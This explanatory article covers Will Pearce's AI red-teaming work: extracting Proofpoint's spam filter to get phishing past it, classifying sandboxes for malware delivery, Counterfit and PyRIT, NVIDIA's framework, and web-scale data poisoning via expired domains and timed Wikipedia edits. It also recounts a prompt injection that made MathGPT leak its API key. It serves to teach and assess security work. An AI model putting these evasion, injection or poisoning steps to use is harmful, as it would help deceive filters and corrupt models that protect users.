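# Will Pearce's work in AI red teaming at Microsoft, NVIDIA and Dreadnode

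## Will Pearce's career and the first attack on an email filter

Will Pearce is a security researcher who attacks machine-learning systems to find their weaknesses before criminals do. A machine-learning (ML) system is a model together with the data, servers, code and processes that people use to build and run it. Pearce came to this work from ordinary network intrusion, which he did at a consultancy that companies paid to break into their networks. He has since worked on ML security at Microsoft, the chip maker NVIDIA and Dreadnode, which he founded with a former colleague, Nick Landers.

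The dates of Pearce's job moves are approximate. He was a senior security consultant at Silent Break Security in Utah until about August or September 2020. That date is inferred from a podcast episode recorded after 3 May 2021, Microsoft's *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, in which he said he had been at Microsoft for "nine months-ish". He led the red team of Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group and still held that post at the Black Hat Europe conference in 2021. By 2022 he had moved to NVIDIA, as the security conference Swiss Cyber Storm (2022) introduced him as a researcher on the company's AI Red Team. Sources differ on his rank there. NVIDIA's author page, *Will Pearce*, calls him a senior security researcher, while a later profile, SANS's *Will Pearce*, and a news report, SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems*, say he led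 the team. A company profile, OODA Loop's *Dreadnode*, dates the founding of Dreadnode to 2023, with Pearce as chief executive and Landers as chief technology officer.

### Terms

A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The practice began in the military. 7ASecurity's *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026) explains that a penetration tester looks for every weakness in a system, whereas a red team imitates one targeted attack and so also tests whether the defenders notice and respond. AI red teaming targets systems that contain machine-learning models, including the models' behaviour. Pearce told Microsoft's interviewers that it is in many ways the same as traditional red teaming, because a model is still a file on a server. The extra skill is knowing how to alter an input to get the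 output one wants.

Attackers often have only black-box access, meaning that they can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but not its inner workings. They can sometimes learn more from other parts of the system. In one case in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, researchers had black-box access to a malware detector that the security company Kaspersky ran in the cloud. But the program that prepared files for the detector was on the user's own machine, and the researchers reverse-engineered it to learn which features of a file the detector received.

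*Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pearce and Severi, 2021), written for security professionals, describes five attacks and what each requires. Poisoning happens before a model goes into use, and the other four happen afterwards.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model gives the output the attacker wants | A starting example and the freedom to change it |
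| Model extraction | Queries a model and trains a copy that imitates its answers | A set of inputs and a view of the outputs |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs a likeness of the training data from the model's answers | A known label and the model's confidence scores |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | The record and black-box access |
| Data poisoning | Plants harmful examples in the data from which a model will learn | A way to tamper with the training |

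Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a well-known example of poisoning. Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, so a group of users sent it racist language until it began using such language unprompted with other users.

The 2021 list does not include prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model disregard its instructions and follow the attacker's. MITRE's catalogue has an early example involving MathGPT, an application that asked the language model GPT-3 to write a short program for each maths problem and then ran it. One user told the model to ignore its instructions and write code that would display the server's settings. The application ran the code and displayed the settings, including the secret key it used to access GPT-3.

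### Proof Pudding

In 2019 Pearce and Landers, then both at Silent Break, tried extraction on Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial product that screens companies' incoming mail. A consultancy that sends its clients imitation phishing emails, which trick the reader into opening a link or an attachment, has to get past such filters. They released the code for the attack, known as Proof Pudding, in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) to accompany a talk at the DerbyCon security conference.

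The attack began with the scores that Proofpoint's software wrote into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. An outside sender would not usually see these scores. But some customers' mail servers returned messages addressed to nonexistent recipients with the headers included, according to Proofpoint's advisory, *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). An outsider could therefore send an email and get it back with its scores.

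Pearce said in the podcast that the two then sent all the Enron emails, a large public collection of business messages from the failed energy company, through the filter and recorded the score for each. This gave them a training set labelled by Proofpoint's own model. The headers contained several scores, and MITRE records that the pair chose one, "mlxlogscore", because it correlated with the scores for spam and phishing. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers meaning safer messages.

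They then trained a neural network to predict that score from a "bag of words", which records the words in a message but not their order. Because the network ran on their own machine, they could search for the words that most affected its predictions. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" scored well, while "software", "99" and "unsub" scored badly. Some words may have scored well only because of the words around them in Enron's correspondence, so the pair still had to test their results on the real filter. According to MITRE, the malicious emails they wrote using these results received better scores from the live system.

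A toy version shows why this works. The words and numbers here are invented. Suppose a filter gives every message 500 points, adjusts the total for four words, and blocks anything under 400:

score = 500 + 120 × (meeting) + 80 × (budget) − 150 × (winner) − 200 × (free)

Each bracket is 1 if the word appears in the message and 0 if it does not. The attacker knows none of the five numbers in the formula, but five test messages are enough to find them:

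- A message with none of the words scores 500, which is the starting value.
- "Meeting" alone scores 620, so the word is worth +120.
- "Meeting" and "budget" together score 700, so "budget" is worth +80.
- "Free" alone scores 300, so it is worth −200.
- "Winner" and "free" together score 150, so "winner" is worth −150.

The attacker now has an exact copy. Without sending anything more, they can calculate that a message containing "winner" would score 350 and fail, and that adding "meeting" and "budget" would raise its score to 550 and let it pass with the bait still in it.

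A real filter responds to thousands of words, and their effects interact. Pearce and Landers therefore needed a large collection of emails and a neural network, where the toy example needs only subtraction, and their copy was still an approximation. That can be good enough, since an attacker mostly wants to know whether a word raises or lowers the score. The attacker can also test the copy any number of times without the defender seeing, and the emails used to build it were ordinary office correspondence. Pearce and Severi later called extraction "the most fundamental attack primitive" and described when to use it as "All the time". By Pearce's account, the 2019 code was spread messily over about fifteen files. Counterfit, the tool he later wrote at Microsoft, was meant to tidy up that sort of mess.

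### Proofpoint's reply

The finding entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634. OpenCVE (2020), a site that republishes the catalogue, dates the entry to 30 March 2020 and lists the product as vulnerable through 8 September 2019. It classifies the problem as "Incorrect Comparison", an ordinary type of programming error. That category is an odd fit, because the problem was that the product revealed too much about its ratings of emails.

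Proofpoint accepted that the issue affected every version of Email Protection, but disputed how much it mattered. It said the score that Pearce and Landers had modelled was an interim figure that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the engine producing it played no part in detecting malware. Proofpoint also said it updated its spam rules every five minutes. The "vast majority" of its customers also ran a second engine, which adjusted its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so nobody could copy it by sending a large batch of mail. Proofpoint rated the severity 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low.

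The toy filter helps in assessing Proofpoint's reply. Suppose a rule change between the test messages and the attack moves "meeting" from +120 to −120. A message that the copy scores at 550 would then score 310 on the real filter, which would block it. A second engine with different weights could block the message regardless of its score on the first. This is Proofpoint's best point, though "vast majority" is not a specific figure and means that some customers have only the older engine.

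The effect of the five-minute updates is harder to judge, because Proofpoint gave no figure for how much scores changed from day to day. The updates would make the copy less accurate only if they changed the scores of everyday business words. An update that only added a rule against a new scam would leave most of the copy intact. The remark about the interim score is weaker still. Pearce and Landers chose that score because it moved with the spam and phishing scores, so a message that improves one will tend to improve the others, though it may not improve them enough.

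MITRE treats the better scores as a bypass of the filter, but if Proofpoint is right about the interim score, a better score did not necessarily mean a delivered email. MITRE gives no count of messages that reached an inbox and no measure of how closely the copy matched the original. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, also describes the emails as "going undetected", but it classes its entry as a MITRE case study, so it is hardly independent evidence. In *Dreadnode*, a question-and-answer piece on the website of Decibel, an investor, the founders conceded that the work "lacked any of the normal academic rigor, but it worked". There is good evidence that outsiders could copy the scoring and push scores in the direction they wanted. How many phishing emails this would have delivered, particularly to customers with both engines, is unknown.

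The severity figure of 3.7 also deserves some suspicion. The breakdown Proofpoint published with it lists a slight loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so the figure covers the leaked scores but not any phishing email that someone might write with their help.

Proofpoint advised customers to set the product to reject mail for non-existent recipients, so that no returned messages go out. It said they could also remove the score header, which had no bearing on how well the product worked, according to the company. Without the scores, an attacker can learn at most whether a message got through. Pearce and Severi rank a verdict alone as the least useful kind of output, below one score and well below a full set of them, but they also list an evasion algorithm that needs only the verdict. The remedy makes the attack slower and more conspicuous but doesn't make the model harder to fool.

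### Attacking with machine learning

Proof Pudding was an attack on a model. Around the same time, Pearce and Landers were using their own models to attack networks. As the founders of Dreadnode, they later called these two activities hacking "on" AI and hacking "with" AI. The best-documented early example of hacking "with" AI is a paper on sandboxes, the isolated computers on which security products open suspicious attachments to see what they do. An attacker wants the attachment to do nothing in a sandbox, because malware caught running there ends up with the defenders' analysts. Silent Break's consultants had been reading the list of programs running on the machine that had opened their file and judging for themselves whether it was a sandbox.

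In *Machine Learning for Offensive Security*, Pearce, Landers and Fulda (2020) used classifiers to tell real machines from sandboxes. They collected 384 lists of running programs through phishing emails and labelled them by hand, 324 as real machines and 60 as sandboxes. They reduced each list to three numbers: how many programs were running, how many user accounts owned them, and the ratio of the two. Real machines ran 89 programs on average and sandboxes 31, because people at work keep many programs open, while a sandbox starts up, runs one file and shuts down. The researchers trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a small neural network on these numbers. They reported that the tree was 94.8% accurate and the network 92.7%, and judged both "accurate enough to trust with automated malware deployment decisions".

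The figures don't support that. The tree was tested on 77 lists, 67 of them from real machines. A program that always answered "real machine" would have got those 67 right and scored 87%. The tree got 73 right, six more than that program. It recognised 66 of the 67 real machines but only seven of the ten sandboxes.

The three sandboxes the tree missed are the more serious mistakes for an attacker, because running in a sandbox can expose the whole operation, while wrongly avoiding a real machine loses only one opportunity. If three sandboxes open the same attachment, and the tree recognises each independently with a probability of 0.7, it spots all three only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The 0.7 is itself uncertain because it rests on ten cases, and a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 40% to 89%. Pearce and colleagues reported an F1 score of 0.78 for sandboxes (F1 combines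 the share of sandboxes caught with the share of sandbox verdicts that were correct). They called the score lower than acceptable and blamed the small sample. This is hard to reconcile with trusting the models to make the decision alone.

It is also unclear whether the tree beat the network. The network's reported accuracy was 92.71%, which no whole number of correct answers out of 77 gives, so the two models' scores cannot come from the same 77 lists. The figure would fit 89 correct out of 96, or 356 out of all 384, but a test on all 384 would have included lists the network had already seen in training. The labels are also somewhat circular, because analysts decided which machines were sandboxes by looking at the lists, and the researchers chose features they knew analysts relied on. The accuracy therefore measures how well a model reproduces the team's judgement, including its mistakes.

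The authors preferred the tree anyway because people could follow its reasoning, but they warned that either model might quickly become outdated. Sandbox vendors could change their machines overnight and make all the data irrelevant. An analyst could also send the attackers' server a false list of programs and collect the malware in return. This is another form of evasion, in which the defender alters the input to fool the attacker's model.

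## Testing individual models at Microsoft with Counterfit

At Microsoft, Pearce had many models to attack, which took in text, images, audio and arrays of numbers. At first he wrote a separate script for each attack, which he told Microsoft's interviewers "wasn't scalable". Researchers had published code for many attacks, but most of their libraries handled only one or two kinds of data, and he wanted to use one tool rather than five.

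Pearce wrote a program that let him use several libraries through one set of typed commands. He built it for his own use and didn't expect it to become popular. Microsoft released it as open source on 3 May 2021 under the name Counterfit, which plays on "fitting", or training, a model and refers to Proof Pudding's copied spam filter.

### How Counterfit works

Counterfit's first release took its attacks from two existing libraries, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack. The user supplies a "target", which is code that passes an input to a model and returns the output in a standard form. The model can run in any cloud service, on a company's own servers or on a small device, because the attack only deals with what the target code returns. The user then works much as they would in Metasploit, a popular toolkit for breaking into networks. They list the targets and attacks, pick one of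 each, adjust the settings and run the attack.

The type of data a model takes still limits which attacks a user can run against it. Microsoft's project page, *Counterfit*, gives the example of HopSkipJump, an evasion attack that works on images and tables. A user can run it against the sample model that recognizes handwritten digits, but not the one that classifies film reviews.

Microsoft suggested three uses for Counterfit. Red teams could start from its ready-made attacks instead of writing their own. Organisations could repeatedly scan their models against a baseline, patching weaknesses between scans, which Pearce compared to monthly network scanning. Defenders could learn to recognise attacks from its logs, which recorded every input and output during an attack. Counterfit did not protect models, as Pearce acknowledged when an interviewer asked how it would stop theft.

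The comparison with network scanning slightly overstates what a Counterfit scan can show. A network scan mostly checks for known flaws, while an evasion attack searches for inputs that fool the model, and it can fail because the model is robust or because the search ended too soon. Counterfit also let users randomise the settings, which tests more possibilities, but if one month's scan finds fifteen evasions and the next finds ten, the settings may explain the difference. A baseline is only useful if the starting inputs, the attacks and the number of queries stay the same.

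### An evasion run on a receipt

One of Pearce's examples was expense fraud. An employee spends $20, changes the 2 on the receipt to a 3, and claims $30. Pearce said many automated systems send a result to a person if the model's confidence is below 90%, and otherwise accept it. The employee therefore needs the model to read the altered digit as a 3 with at least 90% confidence.

A black-box evasion run is a loop. The attacker queries the model, alters the input slightly, queries again and keeps the alteration if the score moved the right way. The loop stops when the score reaches the goal or the attacker runs out of queries. All the values in this example are invented:

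| Query | Change to the image of the digit | Confidence in "2" | Confidence in "3" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 97% | 2% | Starting point |
| 2 | Darken some pixels at the lower right | 88% | 10% | Keep |
| 3 | Lighten a patch at the top | 93% | 5% | Undo |
| 4 | Lighten part of the diagonal stroke | 55% | 43% | Keep |
| 5 | Darken a spot in the middle | 30% | 68% | Keep and continue |
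| 6 | Lighten the lower left corner | 5% | 94% | Stop |

The model already gives the wrong answer by query 5. A tester who counted any wrong answer as a success would stop there, and the receipt would go to a person. Real runs usually need far more queries. Dreadnode's documentation describes an algorithm called SimBA that works much like the example in the table, changing one part of the input at a time and measuring the effect on the score. Another algorithm, HopSkipJump, needs only the final label.

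Pearce didn't say which expense system his team tested, how often the attack worked, or whether a person would still have read the altered receipt as $20. The last point matters because if anyone would read $30, the model has read a forged receipt correctly, and the system lacks a check against the card payment. If a person would still read $20, the model has failed, and the 90% rule is the attacker's main obstacle. Raising the threshold to 99% would force the attacker to make some extra queries, but it would also send more honest receipts to staff.

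An attacker can also benefit from a model's uncertainty. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a security company's detector for phishing websites. It blocks a site when its confidence that the site is phishing is high, allows it when confidence is low, and queues the rest for an analyst. Users could still see the queued sites, so an attacker only had to lower the detector's confidence to the middle range. In a test with 126 people, some of the better-made pages fooled most participants.

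### How an engagement ran

Pearce's team chose services where a successful attack would matter, or occasionally ones they wanted to attack "for style points". If a service was already in production, Pearce usually set it up in the team's own Azure account, as a customer would, and attacked it there. If it was unfinished or especially sensitive, the team first agreed rules of engagement and a schedule with its owners. Pearce's example was language models that had memorised personal information from their training data. In both cases, the team then reported what it had done and what it recommended.

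Attacking a service as a customer gives a fair picture of what an outsider can do, but the report then goes to people who may not have asked for one. Pearce found it hard to make such reports persuasive. The harm is obvious when an ordinary red team takes control of a company's network or copies a database of personal details, but making a model mistake a dog for a cat was "a harder sell". The receipt example is a better demonstration because the loss is in dollars.

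Another difficulty, he said, was that organisations had no inventory of their models, so they didn't know what to scan, whereas a network tester can at least try every internal address. Their logs recorded usage and performance but didn't feed into security monitoring. Security staff also tended to lose interest when machine learning came up, because they assumed it meant mathematics. Pearce answered that researchers had already done the mathematics, and a tester only had to get the data into the right format. That is true of launching an attack, but working out why one failed takes more knowledge, and his own team included experienced data scientists.

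### The survey of 28 organisations

When Microsoft launched Counterfit, it cited its own survey, in which 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) give that figure in the introduction to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, but report 22 of 25 in their findings, because three government bodies didn't answer satisfactorily. The first figure may have counted those three as lacking tools. The share is nearly the same either way (89% or 88%).

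The sample was small and included no start-ups. Most of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields, which probably makes the result more worrying, since they ought to be better prepared than most. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

The survey also suggests a mismatch between the attacks Counterfit offered and those that most worried its likely users. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose data poisoning, six chose model stealing and only two chose evasion. According to Microsoft in December 2021, Counterfit's first release provided evasion attacks. An update that month added model extraction, inversion and inference attacks, but not poisoning, which is an understandable omission in a tool for testing finished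 models.

### Whether real attackers use these methods

Pearce largely agreed with the sceptical analyst. In 2021 he said that machine learning was "not really on the radar of attackers", that widespread abuse had not yet appeared, and that his team might have "missed the mark completely".

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of real attacks on AI systems. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would change the model's score, and many academic attacks depend on calculating or estimating it. The researchers first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, where "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

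They then studied a security company's detector for phishing websites, which compares how pages look with the pages of known brands. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the model. The tricks were simple. Twenty-five pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped images, while others stretched the logo or left it out. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

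So attackers were already trying to evade machine-learning systems, sometimes successfully, and Pearce's remark is too strong if it covers any attempt at evasion. It is more defensible if it covers only the algorithms in Counterfit's libraries. Microsoft had added some cruder methods in the December 2021 update, and the project's page lists image attacks such as blurring, cropping and changing proportions, which are much closer to what the phishers were doing.

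But the study examined only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless. The researchers also acknowledged that they couldn't tell for certain how anyone had made a page. In their 2023 presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues answered their own question about real attackers with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

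They offer two reasons why attackers might prefer simple methods. One is that a deployed model is usually part of a larger system. Facebook's spam defences had four layers, the first of which looked for automated activity and tended to block an attacker who sent many queries in a short time. A blocked attacker usually couldn't tell which layer was responsible, and the same input could get different responses. The loop in the receipt example depends on clear, repeatable feedback.

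The other reason is cost, for which the researchers used the Machine Learning Evasion Competition. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in machine learning evasion competition* (2021) announced a contest from 6 August to 17 September, with a bonus prize in each attack track for the best entry that used and extended Counterfit. In the new phishing track, contestants had to alter ten web pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. The detectors returned a probability of phishing, and a page passed if it scored below 0.1. Four teams evaded every detector with every page:

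| Final place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two Kaspersky researchers, who finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Led for part of the contest |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The contest ranked tied teams by number of queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues argue that query counts are a poor measure of the time and expertise an attack requires. The winners had planned to copy the detectors, as Pearce and Landers had done with the email filter, but dropped the idea because it would have taken too many queries. The 42 days they took overstate their effort, because they deliberately waited to see how others did. A criminal who didn't have to ration queries might well prefer the fourth team's method, and Counterfit offered that kind of low-effort automation.

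Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and similarly found that evasion and poisoning happened, but less often than ordinary security incidents. In *Position*, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) wrote that AI security incidents "seem not to occur widely". They knew of only one collection devoted to such incidents, and it held 32. Most broader databases relied on research papers and media reports, so they would miss attacks that victims kept quiet or never noticed.

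More recent work hasn't settled whether real attackers use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence that they do, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new evidence. The distinction may also matter less than it seems because, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out, an attacker could run a similar search by trying random changes and keeping the best.

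Simple evasion is now common. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (July 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Barracuda had found more than a million phishing emails containing hidden, harmless text meant to get them past filters, including AI-based ones. The senders used language models to produce the emails in bulk. This is the same trick as adding "meeting" and "budget" to a scam email, except that the recipient can't see the extra words and the sender doesn't need to copy the filter first.

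### From Counterfit to PyRIT

Counterfit appears to be dormant. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed the last change to Counterfit's code as 4 October 2023. The project had 24 open issues, and Microsoft had not formally archived it.

By then Microsoft (2024) had released another tool, PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit), for systems that generate text and other content. The company said Counterfit was still useful for traditional models but didn't meet its needs for generative ones. PyRIT also began as one-off scripts, which Microsoft's red team started writing in 2022. Pearce, by then at NVIDIA, is not listed as a contributor.

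PyRIT sends a prompt to the target, scores the reply and uses the score to compose the next prompt. Counterfit runs a similar loop, but its attacks can usually work directly from the label or confidence value a classifier returns. Because a chatbot returns text, PyRIT needs a second model to classify the reply as harmful or harmless. Testers supply the first prompts, and PyRIT stores the exchanges for later study. Red teams can use it to look for violent or inaccurate content as well as ways to break in.

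Repetition also matters more, because the same prompt can produce different replies. If a prompt gets a harmful reply once in every 20 attempts on average, a single test would miss the problem 95% of the time, and 20 independent tests would still miss it about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Automation makes repeated testing practical. In one exercise on a Copilot system, Microsoft's AI assistant, the red team generated several thousand malicious prompts and used a model to score the replies, all in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft didn't report how often the scoring model was wrong, and it still recommended manual testing to find what the automated tests had missed.

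## Assessing a whole machine-learning system at NVIDIA

Counterfit tested a model through its inputs and outputs, so it could not help find an unprotected server or a training dataset that outsiders could alter. At NVIDIA, Pearce's team also assessed the data, software and networks around the model. Pearce and his teammate Joseph Lucas explained the team's approach in *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction*, a June 2023 post on NVIDIA's technical blog.

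### The framework

The framework is a chart on which an organisation can place any security problem in an ML system. Its layers are the risks that management cares about, the methods of assessment, the stages of a model's life, and the software and networks underneath. Pearce and Lucas divided the risks into three kinds:

- **Technical risk:** someone compromises the system through a vulnerability.
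- **Reputational risk:** the model performs or behaves in a way that reflects badly on the organisation.
- **Compliance risk:** the system breaks a rule, such as the EU's data protection law, and the organisation faces fines.

One incident can involve all three. If an attacker steals medical records through a flaw in a server, the company has to fix the flaw, report the breach and deal with angry patients.

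A model's life has eight stages: ideation, data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and end-of-life. Each depends on the one before, so an attacker who tampers with data can affect a model that someone else trains months later. Pearce and Lucas therefore wanted security controls between the stages to stop a break-in at one from spreading to the rest.

An assessment has four phases, and they named the staff best equipped for each:

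| Phase | What the testers look for | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information about the system that would help an attacker | Offensive security team |
| Technical vulnerabilities | Ordinary flaws in software and servers | Offensive security team |
| Model vulnerabilities | Extraction, evasion, inversion, membership inference and poisoning | ML researchers |
| Harm and abuse | Bias, malicious uses, and models that don't suit the place where people use them | Responsible AI team |

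An organisation can give each phase to a separate team, but NVIDIA preferred to put the people responsible on the same team or on neighbouring ones. Pearce and Lucas called the gain in learning and effectiveness "undeniable". Their evidence was that security testers had written academic papers and data scientists had received credit for entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This suggests that people learned each other's skills, but not that a combined team finds more flaws than separate ones. A better argument for combining them is that some flaws lie partly in the model and partly in the software, so a specialist in only one might miss part of the problem.

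The framework organises work that a company may already be doing and "does not prescribe behaviors or processes". It has no scale for ranking risks. The post reports no results from a real assessment, so the best way to judge the framework is to try it on a case.

### Weak boundaries

Pearce and Lucas gave several examples of developers trusting something that an attacker may control. One is an application that asks a language model for Python code and passes the reply to `exec` or `eval`, commands that run text as a program. An attacker can then use prompt injection to run code on the server. Developers can reduce the danger by checking the text before it runs. MathGPT, the maths application whose secret key was exposed, had a similar weakness. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*, published in October 2025, still listed this mistake among the most serious problems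 that the team kept finding.

Another example is the pickle, a Python format in which many researchers save models. Opening a pickle can run code hidden inside it, so a pickled model from an untrusted source is as risky as a program from the same source. Avoiding pickles would be safest, but researchers find them convenient. The post's compromise is to allow them during development and block them elsewhere, which means converting each finished model to a safer format such as ONNX.

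Some common development tools can also be used without a password. MLflow, which tracks experiments and models, has no authentication by default, and an attacker who can reach it may be able to run code on its host. TensorBoard, which displays training progress, has no authentication either. Developers often switch off the password on Jupyter, a tool for running code in a web browser. Pearce and Lucas wanted teams to know which tools lacked a login and to restrict who could reach them over the network, but they didn't insist that every tool have one.

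### A scan from the model's server

The post lists seven scenarios for staff to discuss, without answers. In one, someone is scanning the internal network from a server that hosts a language model, contacting many machines to see which respond. An intruder does this to find the next target.

The investigators should start by finding out which program began the scan. It may belong to the company's own security staff, in which case the exercise is short. Otherwise, the weak boundaries above suggest three explanations:

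| Program that began the scan | Probable cause | Control that would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The application that runs the model's code | Prompt injection, then `exec` | Run the code in an isolated sandbox, or don't run it |
| The program that loads models | Code hidden in a pickle | Block pickles outside development |
| A Jupyter server | No password | Require a login and limit network access |

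Suppose the scan came from the application, which answers employees' questions about sales figures by running code that the model writes. The logs record one user telling the model to write a network scanner instead. The attack worked because the model followed the injected instruction and the application ran the resulting code. Running the code in an isolated sandbox with no network access would stop the scan whatever the model wrote. Training the model to refuse would be a weaker fix, because the next attacker can rephrase the request.

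Ownership is less clear, since data scientists may own the model, developers the application, and the IT department the server. Pearce and Lucas suggest asking whether the people responsible for a model would know if someone had changed it. The question is urgent here because anyone who could run code on the server may also have been able to replace the model file. The owners can check by computing the file's cryptographic hash, a value that changes if any part of the file does, and comparing it with the one they recorded at deployment. If they never recorded one, they should reinstall the model from a trusted copy. They also need to know whether the server held passwords for the training data, since the intruder could have used those to reach earlier stages of the model's development.

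A boundary between the server and the company's network would have contained the incident in all three cases. A model server has to answer requests, but it rarely needs to start connections to other machines. A firewall that allowed only replies and a few approved destinations would have blocked the scan, although it wouldn't have protected data already on the server.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* covers six months of assessments of agents, which are language models that plan and take actions with software tools. The agents the team could exploit usually had the same faults: no control over who could use them, tools that could run any code, no limits on outgoing connections, and passwords in plain text.

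Another of the seven scenarios closely resembles Proof Pudding. In it, monitoring software detects someone sending a well-known dataset through a deployed model, as Pearce and Landers did with the Enron emails. A defender who recognised those emails might have realised that someone was copying the filter.

Pearce's team taught a basic version of this method in a two-day course at the Black Hat USA security conference in 2023. According to NVIDIA, students received more than 20 interactive notebooks and 200 slides, covering topics from basic numerical programming to attacks on language models. Most students were just starting to deal with ML security. NVIDIA and Dreadnode repeated the course in 2024, and Pearce, by then at Dreadnode, was one of the instructors.

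### How an expired domain can poison a model

One module of the course covered data poisoning, on which Pearce and eight co-authors had recently published *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could alter a training dataset and studied the effects. This paper examined how an attacker could alter one.

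Their main attack exploits the way researchers share large image datasets. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions. Storing the images would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems, so anyone who wants to train on them downloads them from the original websites, sometimes years later. By then some owners have let their domain names expire. An attacker can buy one of those names and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers called this split-view poisoning, because the people who download the images see different ones from the people who compiled the list.

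Criminals had already exploited this fault by buying the expired domains of defunct banks, and of sites that supplied code to other websites, to steal data or spread malware. In NVIDIA's framework, the fault is a technical vulnerability at the data collection stage that becomes a model vulnerability after training.

It was also cheap to exploit. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. According to the paper's text, $1,000 would have bought between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets, but its table of 2023 figures gives 0.01% to 0.61% for the same ten. Both ranges reach the 0.01% that many known poisoning attacks need.

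To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. The team returned only error messages, but counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M, with 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) replaced. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter wrongly flag an image as obscene worked more than 90% of the time.

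A thousand is far fewer than the 40,000 images that $60 would buy, but the comparison makes the attack look a little easier than it is. The $60 figure assumes that the attacker buys whichever images are cheapest. Because the attacker can't edit the captions, the 1,000 images had to come from addresses whose captions suited the attack, and the researchers allowed $1,000 for those domains.

The other attack targets Wikipedia, which many developers use to train language models. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the page stays in that snapshot for good. The researchers called an edit timed for this moment frontrunning. The timing is predictable because the software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady rate:

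expected time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of last snapshot)

If the last snapshot reached an article 14 hours after it began, the next one should also take about 14 hours to reach it. The researchers' predictions were usually within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time. An attacker needs to edit shortly before the snapshot reaches the article, because an earlier edit might be corrected first. The researchers estimated that an attacker with the best timing could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits to test this and acknowledged that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users would probably keep the real figure lower.

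Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used split-view poisoning and found none. One domain in one dataset had changed hands and was serving different images, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

### The limits of the defences

A dataset's maintainers can guard against split-view poisoning with the same kind of hash that would reveal a replaced model file. They publish a hash of each image, and the downloading software discards any image that doesn't match. Six of the datasets adopted this, and the researchers added the check as an option to the most popular downloading tool.

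The check also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded the rest, so strict checking would discard about 62% of the images still online. A comparison that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can design images to fool it. Hashes also can't help if the attacker bought the domain before the maintainers recorded them, or if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but most of the downloading programs ignored them.

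For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a single malicious edit made at a random time would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24). Another option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Neither defense would stop a subtle edit that looks correct to a human reader.

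### How little poison is enough

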